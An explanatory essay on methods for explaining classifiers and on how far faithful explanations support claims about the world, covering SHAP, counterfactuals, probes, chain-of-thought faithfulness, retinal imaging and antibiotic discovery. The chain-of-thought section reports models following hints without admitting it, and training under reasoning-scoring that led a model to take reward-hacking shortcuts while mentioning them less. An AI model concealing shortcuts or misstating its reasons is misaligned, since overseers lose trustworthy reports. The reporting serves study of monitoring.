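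Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question, such as whether a classifier's output rises or falls as a feature increases, as a statistical test. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "rising" at random 30% of the time would correctly identify 30% of the rising classifiers and 70% of the falling ones, a total of 100%. If the classifier could be any member of a moderately rich family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no test based only on a complete and linear attribution, such as Shapley values, can guarantee a higher total. They mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment, an inference that is invalid in general.

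The theorems describe the worst case. They don't apply to linear classifiers, and a trained network may behave more smoothly than the worst case in its family. A defender of SHAP could fairly argue that real networks are not designed to produce misleading attributions, but a user who accepts this is relying on an assumption about the network that didn't come from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not confined to invented functions. They recommend stating the question precisely and running the classifier many times to answer it. For example, the user can enter 65 km/h to see how slightly more wind would change the score.

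### Looking for a case with a different label

Counterfactual methods apply this advice by searching for the smallest change to a case that gives it a different label. If the storm classifier outputs "storm" for scores above 0.5, clearing the sky leaves today's score at 0.60 and the label unchanged, but raising the needle lowers the score to 0.20 and changes the label. The user can run the classifier on the altered day to check that the counterfactual accurately describes how the classifier responds to that change.

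Changing one signal at a time may not show what a classifier relied on. In another classifier, either the needle or the cloud might be enough for a score of 1. On a day with both, changing only one would have no effect, and a user might decide that neither mattered. Shapley values give each signal 0.5 in this case. Philosophers know the same difficulty from causation, where two assassins each fire a fatal shot and the victim would have died even if only one had fired.

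Searching for the smallest change that alters a label is harder with images. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too slight for a person to see can make a network mislabel a photograph, so the search may find only a faint speckle that means nothing to a doctor. Engineers can restrict the search to realistic images by using a second network to generate them, but the explanation then also depends on which images that network can produce. Usually, more than one realistic change would alter the label. One patient might avoid a "high risk" label by losing weight, by lowering her blood pressure, or by doing a little of both, and if the program reports only one of these options, its user won't learn about the others.

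### Concepts and circuits inside a network

Pixels are poor units for an explanation because people don't diagnose diseases by the brightness of individual pixels. In 2018, Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the impossibility theorems, and her colleagues introduced a method that tests for concepts people can name. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects striped pictures and random pictures without stripes, then records the values they produce in one of the network's internal layers. A simple classifier finds the direction in that layer that leads from the random pictures to the striped ones. The user then measures how often a small push in that direction raises the "zebra" score of zebra photographs, and repeats the procedure with random sets of pictures in place of the striped ones to see what chance would produce.

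Kim and colleagues applied this method to a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often mistook mild disease for moderate. They found that its score for mild disease was sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with moderate disease, which might explain the mistakes. The method can find only what a user thinks to look for. If most of the striped pictures were taken outdoors, the direction may stand for daylight as much as for stripes. A network can also represent a concept that doesn't affect its output, so the user has to check whether a push along the direction changes the score.

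Researchers who study internal features and circuits try to find out what a network represents without choosing the concepts beforehand. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity, not an input measurement. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that carry out a task. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to cars. Its connections from earlier units favoured windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break internal activity into a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

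A researcher can test what a feature does by changing it. In activation patching, for example, she runs a network on two mammograms, one that it labels "dense" and one that it labels "not dense". She copies one internal value from the second run into the first. If the label changes, it depended on something that value carried. This method identifies which internal steps produced the output.

Researchers often give a feature an inaccurate name, or find a circuit that reproduces most of a behaviour but not all of it. A researcher may call a feature "glandular tissue" after looking at the ten images that activate it most, although it also responds to surgical clips in images further down the list. If she switches off one part of the classifier, other parts sometimes compensate, so a part the classifier normally relies on can look unnecessary.

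Attribution methods are a doubtful shortcut for finding out what a classifier relied on. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of intervening on those features. The scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, and no reliable relation to their direction. The weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

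### Testing an explanation against the classifier

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions. Three kinds of test are common for image classifiers.

The simplest way to test an explanation method is to randomize the network's weights, because a map of what the network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this layer by layer and produced the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, but some popular refinements of them still showed crisp outlines of the object, much as an edge detector would. The test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't establish that a method is good, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights.

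Another test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly accuracy falls. If the ranking is right, removing the top pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. But a photograph with grey holes is unlike the training images, and the holes may cause the errors. To address this, Sara Hooker and colleagues retrained the network in 2019 on photographs with the pixels removed. This measures the accuracy of a different network, though, which may have learned to use whatever pixels were left. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses a newer procedure, ROAD, which aims to avoid both the unnatural images and the retraining.

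In the third test, the tester plants a shortcut, so the right answer is known, and then looks for it in the explanation. A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white square to the top left corner of every training image of a car and none of the images of cats. The highest point of a saliency map fell on the square in 96% of the test images that had one. For Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with a late layer of the network to make a coarse heat map, the figure was 100%.

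This would be reassuring if explanations highlighted the square only when a network had learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks on three versions of the same cat and dog photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The AUC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that these networks had relied on it. The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a form of SHAP, to all the networks.

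The methods highlighted the watermark in every group, including the networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the test photograph had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave the marked area, while what the network had learned about the watermark accounted for at most 3%. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted on one of these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network was using it as a shortcut.

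This doesn't show that the maps were false. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse when watermarks favoured dogs in the test photographs (an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.90), so the watermark influenced their outputs too. The maps may have shown that influence correctly while being useless for telling the groups of networks apart. In the textbook's demonstration, Grad-CAM's highest point still fell on the empty corner in 92% of test images without the white square, compared with 56% for the saliency map. That result is harder to attribute to eye-catching marks. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, so it may do better than the methods they criticise.

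Clark and colleagues describe a further complication, which they call suppression. Suppose a barometer's needle also drops when the room is warm. A good classifier would use the room's temperature to correct the needle's reading, so an explanation that attributes a large share of the prediction to temperature would be faithful, even though room temperature has nothing to do with storms. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation doesn't, on its own, tell us about the world.

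Tests with planted shortcuts also make the methods look better than they are, because the tester knows where to look. An engineer who doesn't suspect a hospital's marker on an X-ray may not notice a bright patch over it on the heat map. If she does suspect the marker, she can skip the heat map, erase the marker from a few hundred X-rays, and count how many of the classifier's labels change.

### Classifiers that people can read

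Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque classifiers and use readable ones instead. Her main argument is that an explanation that agreed with the opaque classifier on every case could replace it. If the explanation agrees on only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the classifier in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

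Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 items of information. Rudin and colleagues trained a classifier that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can see which rule applied and point out if the record of prior offences is wrong. Rudin holds that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth for data of this kind, where each feature already has a meaning.

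Much of the reply concerns other kinds of data, such as free text, which no short list of rules sorts as well as a large language model does. Rudin and colleagues have also built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. A bird gets its label because its head resembles a stored head, for example. But the network still computes that resemblance from many internal values, and a user may not know whether it depends on the head's colour or its shape.

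Critics can also reject the dilemma. Newton's law of gravity is a good explanation of most orbits, because physicists know where it fails. An explanation that was wrong about 10% of a network's outputs would be useful if its users knew which 10%. This is a good reply in principle, but few post-hoc methods show where their explanations fail.

Being able to read a model's rules doesn't always help people judge it. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, participants predicted apartment prices with the help of a model's estimates. Those who could see the model's simple formula were better at working out what it would estimate but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more numbers to attend to.

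Rudin's case for readable classifiers is strongest where a classifier has a modest number of meaningful inputs and someone could lose their freedom or health because of a wrong label. Anyone who wants to use an opaque classifier in such cases should first find out whether a readable one performs as well. Being able to read the classifier would tell them only what it relied on.

### Labels that come with a stated reason

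Language models complicate the claim that a classifier outputs a label without a reason. If asked to sort a medical report into "urgent" or "routine" and say why, a language model will usually give a fluent reason. Models trained to solve harder problems also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a way to check such explanations without examining the model's internals. The researcher changes one detail in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions that detail. The explanation can fail by omitting a detail that affected the decision or by citing one that didn't.

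Most studies look for omissions. They ask a multiple-choice question, which is a classification task with a label for each answer, and then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning admits the influence of the hint. The score is

cases where the reasoning admits the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

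Young (2026) recounts the early results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could follow a planted bias without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) then found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Later scores are higher but depend heavily on the test. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not clearly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of admitting the influence, and updates to the model may account for the rise. Models admitted using an answer key obtained without permission 79.4% of the time, but admitted following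 an answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

The scoring method made as much difference. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Another method counted any phrase such as "the professor believes" as sufficient, and used judges only when there was no such phrase. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%. Models therefore seem to have mentioned the professor in nearly every case, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason. For example, a model influenced by the hint might write "the professor says C, but let me work it out", then present its own working as the reason for answering C.

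The test can also count a chance switch to the hinted answer as influence. With four options, a model that switched at random from the right answer to another would land on the hinted one about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 32.4% of them both the reasoning and the answer referred to the hint, in 55.4% only the reasoning did, and in 11.8% neither did. Young describes models as suppressing the admission. The counts don't support so strong a reading, because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, users often see only the final answer, and it usually doesn't mention the hint.

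In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) looks for the opposite failure, in which a model gives a reason it may not have used. In one case, a model had to choose a film by when its director died. It said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect, so the stated reason did play some part in the model's choice on this question.

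The evidence across many questions was mixed. In one group of three models, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were 3.57 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). Rastogi didn't find a reliable difference in a second group of models, or in the first group when the questions had six options instead of four. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion weights, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

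Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Young notes that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a high score, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a related result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about a small training run that was not part of any released model. The scoring process had access to the model's written reasoning, and terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in that reasoning over the run. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

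In the solutions, however, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This comparison is good evidence that scoring the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, although it rests on small runs at one company. Reasoning has also been exposed to scoring by accident elsewhere. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, relays Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the scoring process during the training of Claude Mythos.

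When Corfield and colleagues wrote in 2009, a classifier output a class name and perhaps a probability. A language model used as a classifier can also state a reason, but that reason is a further output, which training can change separately from the label, so it may not describe what the label depended on. An astronomer using Newton's law, by contrast, has to put in the star's mass to calculate the length of a planet's year, so when she cites the mass as a reason, she is citing something her prediction depended on.

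A chain of thought comes closer to this when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. Researchers have tested whether the answer depends on the written steps by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and Young reports that the effect varied a good deal from task to task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring, partly because better models can do more without it. Sorting a report into "urgent" or "routine" may need no written steps. If the model says it chose "urgent" because of a shadow on the lung, a doctor can delete the sentence about the shadow from the report and ask again. If the label stays the same, the shadow may have been one of several sufficient reasons, or it may have played no part.

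## Moving from the classifier's reasons to reasons in the world

Suppose the doctor deletes the sentence about the shadow and the label changes from "urgent" to "routine". She now has good evidence that the model relied on the shadow, but not that the shadow has anything to do with how ill the patient is. Oh and Jin argue that she couldn't get that second kind of evidence by testing the model's accuracy more thoroughly or by describing its workings more precisely.

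### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

The argument involves a phenomenon, a classifier that scientists train to predict it, and an explanation of the classifier. Scientists check the classifier's reliability by comparing its outputs with what happened, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the classifier. Even if both checks go well, it doesn't necessarily follow that the explanation fits the world.

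Oh and Jin reply that the two checks support different kinds of claim. A good record of predictions gives scientists a reason to believe the outputs. A faithful explanation describes how a piece of software arrives at them. Scientists who want to know how the phenomenon works need a claim about its structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, and neither check uses any information about that. The barometer rule is a simple example:

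| Comparison | Result for the barometer rule |
|---|---|
| The rule's labels with the weather | The labels are right on 91.4% of days |
| The explanation "it relies on the needle" with the rule | The explanation is exactly right |
| The same explanation with what produces storms | The needle plays no part in producing them |

Even a perfect barometer would not show whether the needle or the air pressure is a cause of storms. Its needle would read low exactly when the pressure was low, so as long as nobody touched the needle, a rule based on the needle and a rule based on the pressure would give the same label every day. Both would be right 96% of the time. Explaining the rules faithfully would mean citing the needle for one and the pressure for the other, but recording another thousand days in the diary would not show which of them is a cause.

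The first of Oh and Jin's three cases is the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied, which relied partly on the left and right markers on X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping markers between images with and without the disease, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. An explanation that lists both the markers and the cloudy areas of lung is faithful, but it doesn't distinguish the spurious feature from the medically relevant one. People could tell which was spurious because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

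Those networks at least did worse at new hospitals, but another network could rely on a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as the way staff position sick patients for the X-ray. A sick patient positioned as healthy people usually are could expose the shortcut, but if it always works, no such patient ever turns up. Researchers would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they would be using knowledge about the disease or about hospitals that did not come from the network or its explanation.

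In the last case, the classifier agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on nothing spurious, but the steps it uses to compute its outputs might still have no counterpart in the phenomenon. Another classifier could give identical outputs through steps that do match, and both would get perfect scores for reliability and faithfulness. A scientist who happened to have the matching classifier would believe something true about the world, but with the other she would have had equally good evidence for a falsehood. Oh and Jin conclude that her true belief would be luck rather than knowledge.

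The problem is older than machine learning. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth, can give the same planetary positions in the sky as Copernicus's. Astronomers needed another kind of evidence to choose between them, such as the tiny yearly shifts in the positions of nearby stars.

The last case is also less general than it looks, because it depends on what counts as an input. If the inputs include days on which someone sets the needle or the pressure from outside, a classifier that is right on all of them must be right about how those changes would affect the weather. Woodward's account of explanation requires that kind of information, and a faithful explanation of the classifier would convey it, but still wouldn't show how low pressure brings a storm. Oh and Jin can answer that interventions on the phenomenon are among the outside evidence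 they ask for. Their argument is therefore most convincing when engineers have measured reliability on passively recorded cases, as they usually do.

Training only classifiers that have the right causal structure, much as Loog's engineer sorts fruit with two models of physiology, would not fully avoid the problem. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation of such a classifier would contain something true about the world, but it would only repeat an assumption that the engineer had built in. The engineer would also have fixed only the parts and their connections, so training could still produce a way of carrying out each step that is nothing like nature's.

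### How something could happen and how it does

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it does. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin are scattered over a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board divides into blocks of one kind, even though a coin will stay where only 30% of its neighbours are like itself.

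The model shows that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city without any racism in its institutions, but showing that they did segregate a real city required evidence about how people choose where to live. Sullivan notes that William Clark's tests in the early 1990s provided limited evidence of this kind.

Oh and Jin deny that an accurate classifier and a faithful explanation are enough to support a how-actually claim, but they allow scientists to use the explanation as a candidate hypothesis. This may seem to leave their argument with little force, since many scientists want only a hypothesis to test. Oh and Jin themselves say that a scientist wouldn't publish a claim about mechanism based on a feature attribution alone, so they are partly warning against a mistake that careful researchers already avoid.

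They add that even a candidate needs outside support. It must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or be open to an empirical test. The last condition is very easy to meet. "The needle causes storms" meets it, because holding the needle down for ten days would test the claim. If being testable is enough, how often such candidates survive testing is what matters.

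Suppose that 1,000 genes might contribute to a disease, that 10 of them do, and that a laboratory can afford to test 50. If it picks at random, it will find an average of 0.5 relevant genes. If it instead tests the 50 genes that a classifier relied on most and finds 5 that matter, it has done ten times better by using the classifier's explanation. The argument can therefore allow that such explanations supply useful candidates, since anyone who treated a candidate as a finding before the test would still have been wrong nine times out of ten. The laboratory could learn this success rate only by testing candidates, not from the classifier's accuracy.

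### Opacity or missing evidence

Sullivan draws a more hopeful lesson from the distance between models and the world. A climate scientist whose program calculates 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 doesn't care whether the computer keeps a running total or breaks the problem into smaller ones. Similarly, people can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without following each coin. In her view, the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its subject, rather than the model's opacity.

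Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One labels photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network's outputs can help doctors explain why they should remove a particular mole. Deep Patient, developed at Mount Sinai in New York, used the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did little to predict who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the development of disease.

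Sullivan's last example is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs from dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91% of the time, compared with 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating photographs, which those hormones would not explain. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of why people differ in sexual orientation.

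The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that links to the world matter, but they think opacity matters too. The comparison of the three networks can't settle this, because it holds opacity constant and so doesn't show what reducing it would do. They also reject the analogy with multiplication. Anyone who knows what a factorial is knows what the program should output for any number, but nobody has a comparable definition of what makes an image a handwritten 7, and there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. They point out that Deep Patient shows how disease prediction is possible, which is different from describing a possible cause of disease.

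Their best argument is that people often can't look for the missing evidence until they know what the network relied on. They cite a hospital case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A readable model trained on the records of pneumonia patients had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was true, but only because hospitals treated those patients more intensively, so it would have been a bad reason to send them home. Doctors could spot the problem because they could read the rule. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network trained on the same records, since it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. Sullivan is right that reading a model doesn't establish a link to the world, but in this case it was how people found out which link was in doubt.

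Another philosopher, Florian Boge, separates ignorance of how a network learned from ignorance of what it learned, and thinks the latter is a new problem for science. Unlike β in the epidemic model, which stands for how readily a disease spreads, a network's weights don't stand for anything in particular, so scientists have to find out what it learned in other ways. In 2018, for example, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data to remove the information carried by a chosen quantity. For one version of the particle, removing the information about mass was enough to destroy the network's performance. For another, they also had to remove the information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerged.

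This worked because physicists already had the concepts of mass and angle. Boge worries that a network could find a pattern for which nobody has a concept yet, leaving scientists without the words to explain their discovery. He doesn't think this is bound to happen. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, are more optimistic about neuroscience. They admit that networks are hard to understand but deny that there is a fundamental trade-off between better prediction and understanding the brain.

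Two years before the 2026 critique, its first author, Nick Oh, defended post-hoc explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares them with the reasons human experts give. Experts often reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and studies have found that what they attend to can differ from what they report. People still trust experts with good records, and Oh thinks they can extend similar trust to explanations of networks. In his view, an explanation may simplify as long as its users know its limits. He calls this "bounded factivity". He argues that scientific knowledge then comes from "mediated understanding", in which researchers move back and forth between the model's behaviour, the explanation, what they know of the subject, and experiments.

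The comparison with experts does not fully support this defence, because a chess master's record is a good reason to trust her moves but not necessarily her account of why they work. The rest of the defence is easier to reconcile with the later critique than the titles suggest. Oh already required hypotheses drawn from a model to pass empirical tests, so a scientist following either paper would end up doing laboratory work. The papers differ mainly in how much credit they give the explanation. The 2024 paper treats it as an active part of producing knowledge, while the 2026 paper requires the premises that justify a claim about the world to come from outside the explanation.

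### Sex in a photograph of the eye

Some of the best-known evidence in this debate comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, including age, smoking and sex. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients in Britain and the United States. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in each of two groups of new patients, 12,026 British and 999 American.

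Ophthalmologists were surprised, since nobody had taught them to see a person's sex in the retina. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, tests suggest that they do no better than chance at identifying it. The result has also held up in later studies. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with a network that doctors built without writing any code. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports the same figure for single photographs and 0.95 after averaging over both eyes.

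Poplin and colleagues also tried to find out what the networks relied on. They produced heat maps for each task and asked ophthalmologists to describe what the maps highlighted in 100 photographs, without telling them which task each map belonged to. The maps for predicting sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the main ones, so they may not show what the main networks relied on. Even a faithful map would show only which area mattered, and the disc has a shape, a colour and blood vessels, any of which might matter.

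Later studies pointed to different parts of the eye. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, a review, lists the optic disc and blood vessels for two studies, but the fovea, the optic nerve and the main arcs of blood vessels for Korot and colleagues. Korot and colleagues had evidence besides heat maps for the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. When they tested their network on 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it correctly classified 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea but only 69.4% of those with a diseased one.

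This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't change anyone's fovea, and eyes with a diseased fovea may differ in other ways too. They also ran the network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the main parts of the retina weren't clearly visible. It was still right about 77% of the time, compared with 86.5% on good photographs, so some of what it used must be present even in images where experts can't see the anatomy properly.

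Other researchers started from features that people can name and measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work on young adults, in which women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea. A simple formula based on features like these reached an AUC of about 0.78. These are differences between real eyes, and anyone can look for them without a network. But the sample contained only 111 people, with an average age of about 26, so the results don't show that these features account for a fixed share of the networks' success.

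*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Munk and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which capture the layers beneath the retina's surface. Men's and women's retinas therefore probably differ below the surface too. Some studies have found differences in thickness and blood flow, and researchers have suggested sex hormones as a cause, but Korot and colleagues say there is no consensus.

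Why men's and women's retinas differ is also a separate question from how the network tells them apart. A person is not female because of the shape of her optic disc, so the features that support the label can't explain why the label is true. The label is reliable and researchers have several candidates for what the networks use, but they don't have a how-actually explanation of why the retinas differ. To get one, they could measure a named feature directly and follow it in people whose hormone levels change. They would also need to rule out a shortcut that works in every clinic, such as some difference in how photographs of men and women turn out.

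Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, might say that the network already understands something about eyes. He counts a system as understanding a property if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that networks often meet this standard, though they generally fall short of the scientific ideal. Even if he is right, ophthalmologists don't yet share the network's understanding.

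### From part of a molecule to an antibiotic

Drug researchers can test a network's reasons more easily, because they can buy or make a molecule and put it in a dish of bacteria. In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, a search algorithm cut away parts of the molecule to find a small fragment that the networks would still score highly. The researchers called this fragment a rationale.

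At that point they had a claim about the network. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the families of molecules that the rationales suggested. One family worked against bacteria that resist standard antibiotics, including MRSA, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice. Further experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. Each step required evidence of a different kind:

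| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network gives the compound a high score because of this fragment | Running the network on the fragment |
| Compounds that contain the fragment often stop bacteria growing | Testing compounds on bacteria |
| A compound can reduce an infection | Treating infected mice |
| The bacteria die because their membrane gradient fails | Measuring the gradient in treated bacteria |

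Only the first row is about the network. The rationale was valuable because the researchers used it to choose which families to test, but the explanation of why the bacteria die involves a membrane, which was not among the network's inputs. The experiments in the second row don't show that the fragment itself causes the antibacterial activity, since molecules that share a fragment often share other features. Chemists would need to compare molecules that differ only in the fragment to show that.

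In a 2025 case, Jon Stokes and colleagues had found a compound, enterololin, that acts against *E. coli* and related gut bacteria, but they didn't know how it worked. They got an initial hypothesis from DiffDock, an AI system that predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. DiffDock predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps carry fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane. This was a how-possibly explanation, since blocking that transport could kill the bacteria. But a molecule that is predicted to fit a protein may not do so in a cell.

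The researchers then grew *E. coli* resistant to the drug and found mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also used gene editing to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target, and recorded which genes the drug made more or less active. The results all pointed to the same transport system. The mutations are especially good evidence because a change in the suspected target changed what the drug did. DiffDock's prediction saved the researchers time by giving them a first place to look. If it had been wrong, the resistant bacteria would still have had mutations in the genes for LolCDE, so the researchers could confirm the prediction without knowing why DiffDock had made it.

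## Testing whether a predictor has learned the underlying model

In the drug studies, people took hypotheses from a network and tested them on bacteria. A network trained only to predict might go further and learn the law that produces its data. A classifier could then become a scientific model without anyone designing it as one. Planetary orbits are a good test case because researchers can simulate them from a known law. Kepler's rule and Newton's law give the same orbits around the sun, but only Newton's law covers a star of a different mass.

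### Adapting a predictor to a new task

To test whether a network has learned the underlying model, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a trained network a new task with very few examples and look at how it generalises. Checking more orbits wouldn't answer the question, because a network that only extends curves could pass.

Suppose the new task is to output the force on a planet, and the examples are a force of 8 at distance 1 and a force of 2 at distance 2. Several rules fit both examples but give different forces at distance 4. An inverse-square law gives 0.5, a straight line gives −10, and a force that falls to a quarter with each unit of distance gives 0.125. The learner's answer therefore reveals its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when more than one fits the data. A network that already computed gravity to predict orbits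 should tend towards 0.5.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into a general test, the inductive bias probe. The researcher first specifies the state, which is everything that matters under the suspected law, such as the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then creates many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state, and fine-tunes (continues training) a separate copy of the network on each. If the network relies on the state, each copy should give the same answer for cases with the same state, and often different answers for cases with different states.

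The board game Othello is a simple example because players can reach the same board by different orders of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games, until its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on boards labelled 0 or 1 at random. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. It was worse at telling different boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves. It seems to have kept the information it needed to choose a legal move and lost some of the other information about the board.

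An identical network that had never seen a game scored at least as well, with 0.71 and 0.84. But when the task was to predict which player had more pieces, the network trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. Training on games had taught the network something useful about the board that the test with random labels didn't detect. A low score on the probe is therefore not evidence that a network has learned nothing about the state.

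### A network trained on simulated orbits

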